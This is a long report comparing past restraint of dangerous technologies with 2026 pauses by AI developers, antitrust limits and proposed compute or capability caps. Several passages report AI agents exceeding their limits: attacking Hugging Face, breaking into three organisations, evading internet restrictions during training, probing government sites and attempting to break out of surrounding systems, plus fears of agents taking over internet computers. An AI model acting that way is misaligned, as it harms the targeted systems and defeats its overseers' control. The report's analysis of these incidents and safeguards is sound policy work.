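The general pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions in each experiment to its estimated danger. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The penalty for breaking them was losing that funding, which didn't threaten private companies.

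The rules slowed research but did not stop it. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene were found to have used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it. They said they had destroyed the material and started again. A year later, scientists working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982. As the feared accidents did not happen and experiments suggested that the risks were lower than expected, the NIH relaxed most of its rules.

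The researchers used a short pause to work out how to manage the risk, so the case is evidence against treating stopping and managing as alternatives. It is weaker evidence about what people will do when a lot of money is at stake, because nobody had built a business on the method by 1974. Genentech was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended.

### Biological weapons: a prohibition with a large violation

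In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had already turned several diseases into weapons. The US military then destroyed its stocks. This was a smaller sacrifice than it might appear, because the United States had nuclear weapons, many officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle, and cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries.

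The Biological Weapons Convention extended this decision to other countries. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Almost 190 countries have joined, and the ban has no end date.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

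The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention but expanded its own programme at about the time it joined. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, was a large part of this effort, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

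Someone compiling a list of restrained technologies in 1985 could easily have counted biological weapons as a success. Today's lists may likewise include technologies for which nobody has discovered the violations. AI Impacts gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider wrong.

The ban still achieved something. No government now openly claims a right to these weapons, the United States has not restarted its programme, and most members appear to have kept their word. The convention shows that a prohibition can last for half a century and restrain most countries, but also that a great power can break one on a huge scale for many years without being caught.

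### Ozone-destroying chemicals: a diversion

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

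The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened it until it required rich countries to stop producing CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. World production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010, according to the countries' own reports. If production had grown by 3% a year from 1987, it would have almost doubled by 2010.

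Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, which gave them reasons to do so. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit by hosting production that members had banned. Richer members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories.

Violations leave traces in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The cheating lasted for years, but outsiders discovered it without a defector or access to a factory.

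Substitutes made CFCs much easier to give up. People could keep their refrigerators, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, earned only a small share of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. But some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

Scientists who advise the treaty's members estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. This is the most successful of the four cases and clearly supports diversion. It is much weaker evidence on whether people would give up cooling and insulation if they had no other way to get them.

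### Mirror bacteria: a prohibition before the fact

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life uses mostly one form of each. Natural proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, viruses and many antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of particular molecules, so such a bacterium might escape them and spread through people, crops and wildlife.

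Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying, and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risk. They thought the technology was at least ten years away.

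The sums were small. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants from 2019 for work on mirror cells, together worth nearly $4 million. It could not determine how much the European Union or China had spent.

The warning has led to many statements but little binding law. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium.

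WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions early work towards mirror bacteria, while BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Both can be true, because much of the work that would make mirror bacteria possible has other purposes. Some researchers make mirror proteins, which last longer in the body, as potential drugs. Others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and someone could eventually combine the two lines of work to make mirror bacteria.

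This makes it hard to decide what to forbid. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror life that can copy itself as extraordinarily high. The mirror ribosome, a synthetic version of the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, falls between the two. Some scientists want to make one because it would make mirror molecules easier to produce, while others think it is too close to a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of the final danger, because otherwise even a small breach would put the world at risk.

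In the same article, the biochemist David Perrin questions whether the danger is so great. He points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Further experiments on mirror molecules could settle some of these questions without anyone making a mirror cell.

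Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention has to come first because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. Learning from accidents, as in aviation, would therefore come too late. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country is doing so, and to work with China in particular. They worry about people who reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk or imagine that mirror life would make a usable weapon.

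Most people, though, give up almost nothing by not building mirror bacteria. Grace compares some forms of coordination to the whole world not eating sand, which requires no treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it. Mirror bacteria may be a similar case as long as scientists agree about the danger. The restraint has not yet been tested by a laboratory that could build one and expects to gain from it, so it is too early to count it as a lasting prohibition. Research on mirror molecules gives scientists a partial alternative.

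### How frontier AI compares

The table gives rough judgements of how each technology looked to the people who had to decide whether to hold it back.

| Technology | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Safer substitute | Expected profit | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Medium | The same work with precautions | Uncertain | Low |
| Biological weapons | Dozens of countries | Low | Other weapons | None | Disputed |
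| CFCs | A few large producers | High | Yes | Modest | Low |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Low | Mirror molecules | Very low | Doubtful |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | Medium | Partial | Very high | High |

The small number of organisations capable of building frontier AI makes it easier to hold back. Governments would have to restrain far fewer of them than could have built biological weapons, at least while training remains so expensive.

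Violations of an AI treaty would be easier to find than a hidden germ laboratory but harder to prove than a leak of CFCs. AI Impacts notes that anyone who starts to build a nuclear power station is soon noticed, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Any AI treaty would have to solve this difficulty.

Substitutes exist for some uses. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins can help develop medicines without being able to run a company or break into a computer. But developers of frontier models want a single system that can do almost any mental work, and no collection of narrow tools offers quite that. Diversion could therefore reduce the sacrifice that restraint requires, but not eliminate it as the replacements for CFCs very nearly did.

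Technologies are much harder to hold back when they offer profit or military value. Maas adds that projects were easier to abandon if they promised no profit until they were finished, if one institution controlled them, or if the public disliked them. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI, where companies can sell each model while they develop the next.

The table leaves out how much cheating people can tolerate. If one of 20 equal CFC producers had ignored the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer would still have received 95% of the benefit. If one of 20 AI developers ignored a ban and built a system able to kill everyone, the compliance of the other 19 would only have delayed that system. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, noting that rules that worked equally well for AI might still not be good enough. Partial compliance would help much more with harms that grow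 with the number of AI systems in use.

### The size of the prize

Many people object that none of these technologies promised what AI promises. Insulin, refrigeration and germ weapons were valuable to some people, but nobody expected them to automate most work, speed up all of science and possibly give one country lasting military superiority. Carnegie Endowment (2025) draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, and mirror bacteria, which seem to offer little. On this view, people hold back a technology when they lose little by doing so, and AI would be the first real test of whether they will do so when they stand to lose a lot.

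Grace's models of races show when a larger prize makes restraint harder. In one model, a side loses one unit by building AI. The AI may cause a catastrophe, in which case each side loses ten units. If it doesn't, and only one side built AI, that side takes ten units from the other. With these payoffs, a side should build AI whether or not its rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and should not build it in either case if the chance is above 90%. Between those thresholds, it should do the same as its rival.

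If the prize were 100 units instead of ten, building alone would be worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe reached about 90%. But if the builder also stood to lose 100 units in a catastrophe, the limit would drop back to just under 50%. The objection therefore holds only if the prize grows faster than the builder's own potential loss. An AI powerful enough to deliver the greatest benefits might also be able to kill the people who built it.

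Even a developer whose rival is racing may do better by slowing down. In another of Grace's models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, but its system gets half the benefit of the cautious developer's safety work. Grace finds that the cautious developer should put everything into safety and accept that it will lose the race, because making the rival's victory safer is worth more than winning without precautions. She warns that these models are probably not very good. This result also depends on the rival using the cautious developer's safety work.

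One reply to the objection is that states and companies have given up large gains in the past. The estimated value of geoengineering is trillions of dollars a year, and faster vaccine trials might have been worth a similar amount during the pandemic. But AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is the question of who could have collected these gains. Earlier vaccines would have benefited society as a whole, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. An AI company can expect to keep a larger share of what its product is worth.

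Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give their owners an obvious military advantage. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the threats it faced were receding. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. Decisions like these have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. States can evidently forgo a large strategic advantage, particularly when they have another source of security. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to gain from nuclear weapons, built them first and never gave them up.

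## Voluntary pauses by AI developers

AI companies rarely paused their own work for safety reasons before 2026, when two of the leading companies paused parts of theirs. An earlier call for a pause had failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

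No major developer announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next family of models, and in July Musk launched a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter. No one released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, although developers kept working throughout. From outside, an ordinary gap between models can look like a pause, so claims of restraint are hard to check.

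Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, still thinks the request made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, the work of making models behave as people intend, but it applies less to a pause for preparing laws, inspections and computer security.

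### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pausing training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

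A company in the two-player race described earlier would reason the same way, since it would lose a great deal by being careful alone and would barely reduce the danger. But if every developer adopts this rule, nobody pauses unless one of them is far ahead.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of risk and safeguards by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had dropped the promise by May 2025, when it released its first model with third-level protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic pointed out that the newer version set some thresholds for the fourth level, though in less detail than it had promised. Anthropic can make such changes because it writes the policy itself. Yet it announced its longest known training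 delay nine months after withdrawing the pledge to pause, so a company can evidently pause without a standing promise to do so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI began pausing some work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other tasks one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and reward good results, which makes it more capable but can also teach it to cheat.

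OpenAI's second reason to slow down was the possible hacking ability of its new model, Astra. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The trade publication Forkast calls this the first time a leading laboratory has stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns.

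During the pause, OpenAI disconnected riskier work from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company later designed and ran its own test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had to pause again within weeks.

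The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent got around limits on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use more broadly for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, and counts it as the company's second in three months. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model.

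Anthropic's first pauses followed its disclosure on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. It suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitoring program. Reports differ on the pause in outside tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company lifted it, while Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* says the company gave no date for lifting it.

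Anthropic's longest delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

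| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Other training and research | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and safety tests | Yes |
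| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents evading internet limits and probing government sites | No fixed length | Work on less capable models | Unclear in early December |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about whether it would stay within its instructions | No fixed length | Use of models already released | Unclear in early December |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins at three organisations | Some weeks | In-house tests, after a brief pause | Yes, according to ITPro |
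| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | The same | Several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | Mostly, by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident; a higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | No, due to start in January |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and that it limited internal use of one advanced model.

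*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. With three such models a year, the rule would apply for 42 days. If the wait were the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the rule would apply for between half and three-quarters of the year. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors who want new models quickly.

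### Pacing and new releases

By mid-August all the frontier AI companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called "pacing" a milder term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

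His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both agreed that development should slow down, and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

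OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after signing the August letter and six days after restarting its largest training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scored Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index, against 53 for the models that had led earlier that month. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both companies said they meant to slow their work rather than stop it.

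These releases didn't break any promise, because Amodei's definition of pacing allowed them. Releases also reflect restraint only after a delay, because developers train a model well before they release it. A training run that starts two months late may not affect the public until well into the following year.

### What six weeks are worth

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If every developer stopped all work on more capable models for six weeks, the loss would be about

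15 × 6/52 = 1.7 points

That is a tenth of the 17 points between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. If progress then continued at its old rate, every later level of ability would arrive six weeks late. On the same assumptions, a complete two-week halt would reduce progress by about 0.6 points.

When only one company pauses, the effect on the frontier is smaller because rivals keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a given score in early June and a rival four weeks later. If Anthropic finishes six weeks late, the rival gets there first, and the frontier reaches that score four weeks late instead of six. The loss is then about 1.2 points. If the rival had already been ahead, Anthropic's pause would not delay the frontier.

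Stopping one kind of work also slows a company less than stopping everything. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay. If the postponed run accounted for half of a company's progress and the other half continued, a six-week pause would set that company back about 0.9 points.

The company may also recover some of the lost time later. If its computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's example, it has about 17% more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken 90 days on the original computers then takes about 77 days, so the company makes up about 13 of the 42 days it lost. It can also use the wait to find better training methods.

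WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92.

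Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. A pause by one company can therefore take away much of its lead while hardly slowing AI as a whole, so a developer might prefer a slowdown that also applies to its rivals.

### Restraint, routine or self-interest

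OpenAI's August pause is evidence against the claim that competition makes any halt impossible. The company stopped its largest training run while its rivals kept working, though no law or treaty required it to. Anthropic said at the time that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, so OpenAI could not count on its main rival to join in. But these halts lasted weeks, and the companies always meant to resume. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to release Astra eventually while pausing work on it. Like the pause in genetic engineering, the cases show that developers can delay dangerous work, but whether a company would give up a profitable model for good is still untested.

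Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part, since fear of authoritarian states would not be a reason to oppose such a pause.

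The commenter RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position in the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. These numbers are guesses, and the conclusion depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. If the rivals slowed down too, and this raised the chance to 90%, Anthropic should prefer a joint slowdown to racing, even by its own estimates.

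Most of the pauses look like ordinary risk management. OpenAI found a fault, stopped the affected work, added safeguards and resumed it, much as authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while Boeing fixed it. But regulators decided when the aircraft could fly again, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume. Outside evaluators could check these decisions, but thezvi says the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

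Without such access, outsiders have to take much on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the run begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a deception. Besides Amodei's word, there is a document in which Anthropic told prospective investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something, although the document doesn't show how much the delay cost.

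Commercial interest could explain some of the companies' enthusiasm for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a slowdown might stave off stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to earn back what they have spent, and burden smaller competitors with expensive safety standards. It could also be an excuse if progress was slowing for other reasons. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which makes this last explanation unlikely for that company.

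Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so it is hard to tell whether investors saw the delay as a serious loss. A decision can be both profitable and safe. OpenAI put off its own stock market listing, saying it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company concerned only with raising money would probably have chosen differently.

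Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. UA.News quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real capture tends to happen slowly and out of public view, unlike the open argument over AI. The charge applies more to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow than to a company delaying its own training run.

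Risk management seems to best explain the August and September pauses, because they followed specific failures and the companies changed specific safeguards before resuming work. Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to judge because no particular failure prompted it. It could reflect unusual caution, a small sacrifice that also brought good publicity, or both.

### The antitrust problem

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. They proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass people, and said a developer should have to show it had controlled the risks of each level of ability before moving to the next. According to UA.News, they want the whole industry to adopt common rules, because a cautious company would otherwise lose to a careless one.

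Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI and Anthropic can each slow down independently, but if they agree to do so, a customer or prosecutor could argue that they are withholding better products, much as a cartel withholds supply to keep prices high.

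Safety may not be a sufficient defence if an agreement to pause AI development is challenged under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the idea that competition itself was unsafe. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department had accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. An AI slowdown might protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged agreement would have harmed it, but both would involve rivals agreeing to develop a technology more slowly.

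Companies can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests, as long as they don't use this cooperation to fix prices or exclude competitors. A joint promise not to train a more capable model before a certain date would be much harder to defend legally. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

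Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone, such as tighter security or pausing its own training, but these leave it exposed to competition from rivals that do less. An antitrust exemption would allow companies to slow down together, though it could also help them protect their lead against newcomers. If a government set the limit, companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

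## Binding limits on AI development

Before a government can limit AI development, it has to decide what to restrict, how to measure it, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Current proposals fall into three groups. Compute caps restrict how much calculation developers may use to train or run a model. Capability limits restrict how capable a model may be, regardless of how it was developed. Speed limits let models keep improving but make developers wait between steps.

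### Why frontier training is easier to observe than data traffic

Frontier training, unlike ordinary data traffic, depends on equipment from a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, including most of Nvidia's AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these processors use.

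The finished chips go into buildings that are hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Nearly 800,000 average American homes use that much electricity.

These buildings are so large because training runs require so much computation. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under favourable conditions. A run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for about two months and draw roughly 140 megawatts. On 1,000 hidden chips, it would take about 16 years.

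This visibility may not last, because China is building its own chip industry, which foreign governments cannot track through ASML and TSMC. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build it, so a policy meant to slow China down could gradually make everyone harder to monitor.

### Caps on computing power

Proposals for a worldwide cap are several years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. A fuller draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules for new training runs:

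| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

People could keep using existing models, but the upper threshold is low. Developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

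At these thresholds, inspectors could not rely on spotting large buildings. A thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and would use about as much electricity as 1,200 homes. The draft therefore has governments track the chips, following new ones from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence work, electricity use and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these sites to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

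Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a week but would need about two years for one of 10²⁴. An owner could therefore exceed the lower threshold on unmonitored hardware, but the upper one would be much harder to reach.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. If either found a violation, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways, which the draft compares to past interventions against illegal weapons programmes. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power.

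Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on both training and operation. A cap on operation limits how fast an AI system can work, so unlike a training cap, it might also restrain a large group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Aguirre would enforce the caps through law and through security features built into AI chips, similar to those in modern phones. He would also make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited tools would have some protection.

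### Capability limits and perplexity

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for measuring how well a model predicts and proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen before. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. In general, if the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

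L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and perplexity is e^L. The quantity L is called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. For a perplexity of 8, it is 2.08.

OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what happened as the score fell. The probabilities in this table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

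| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

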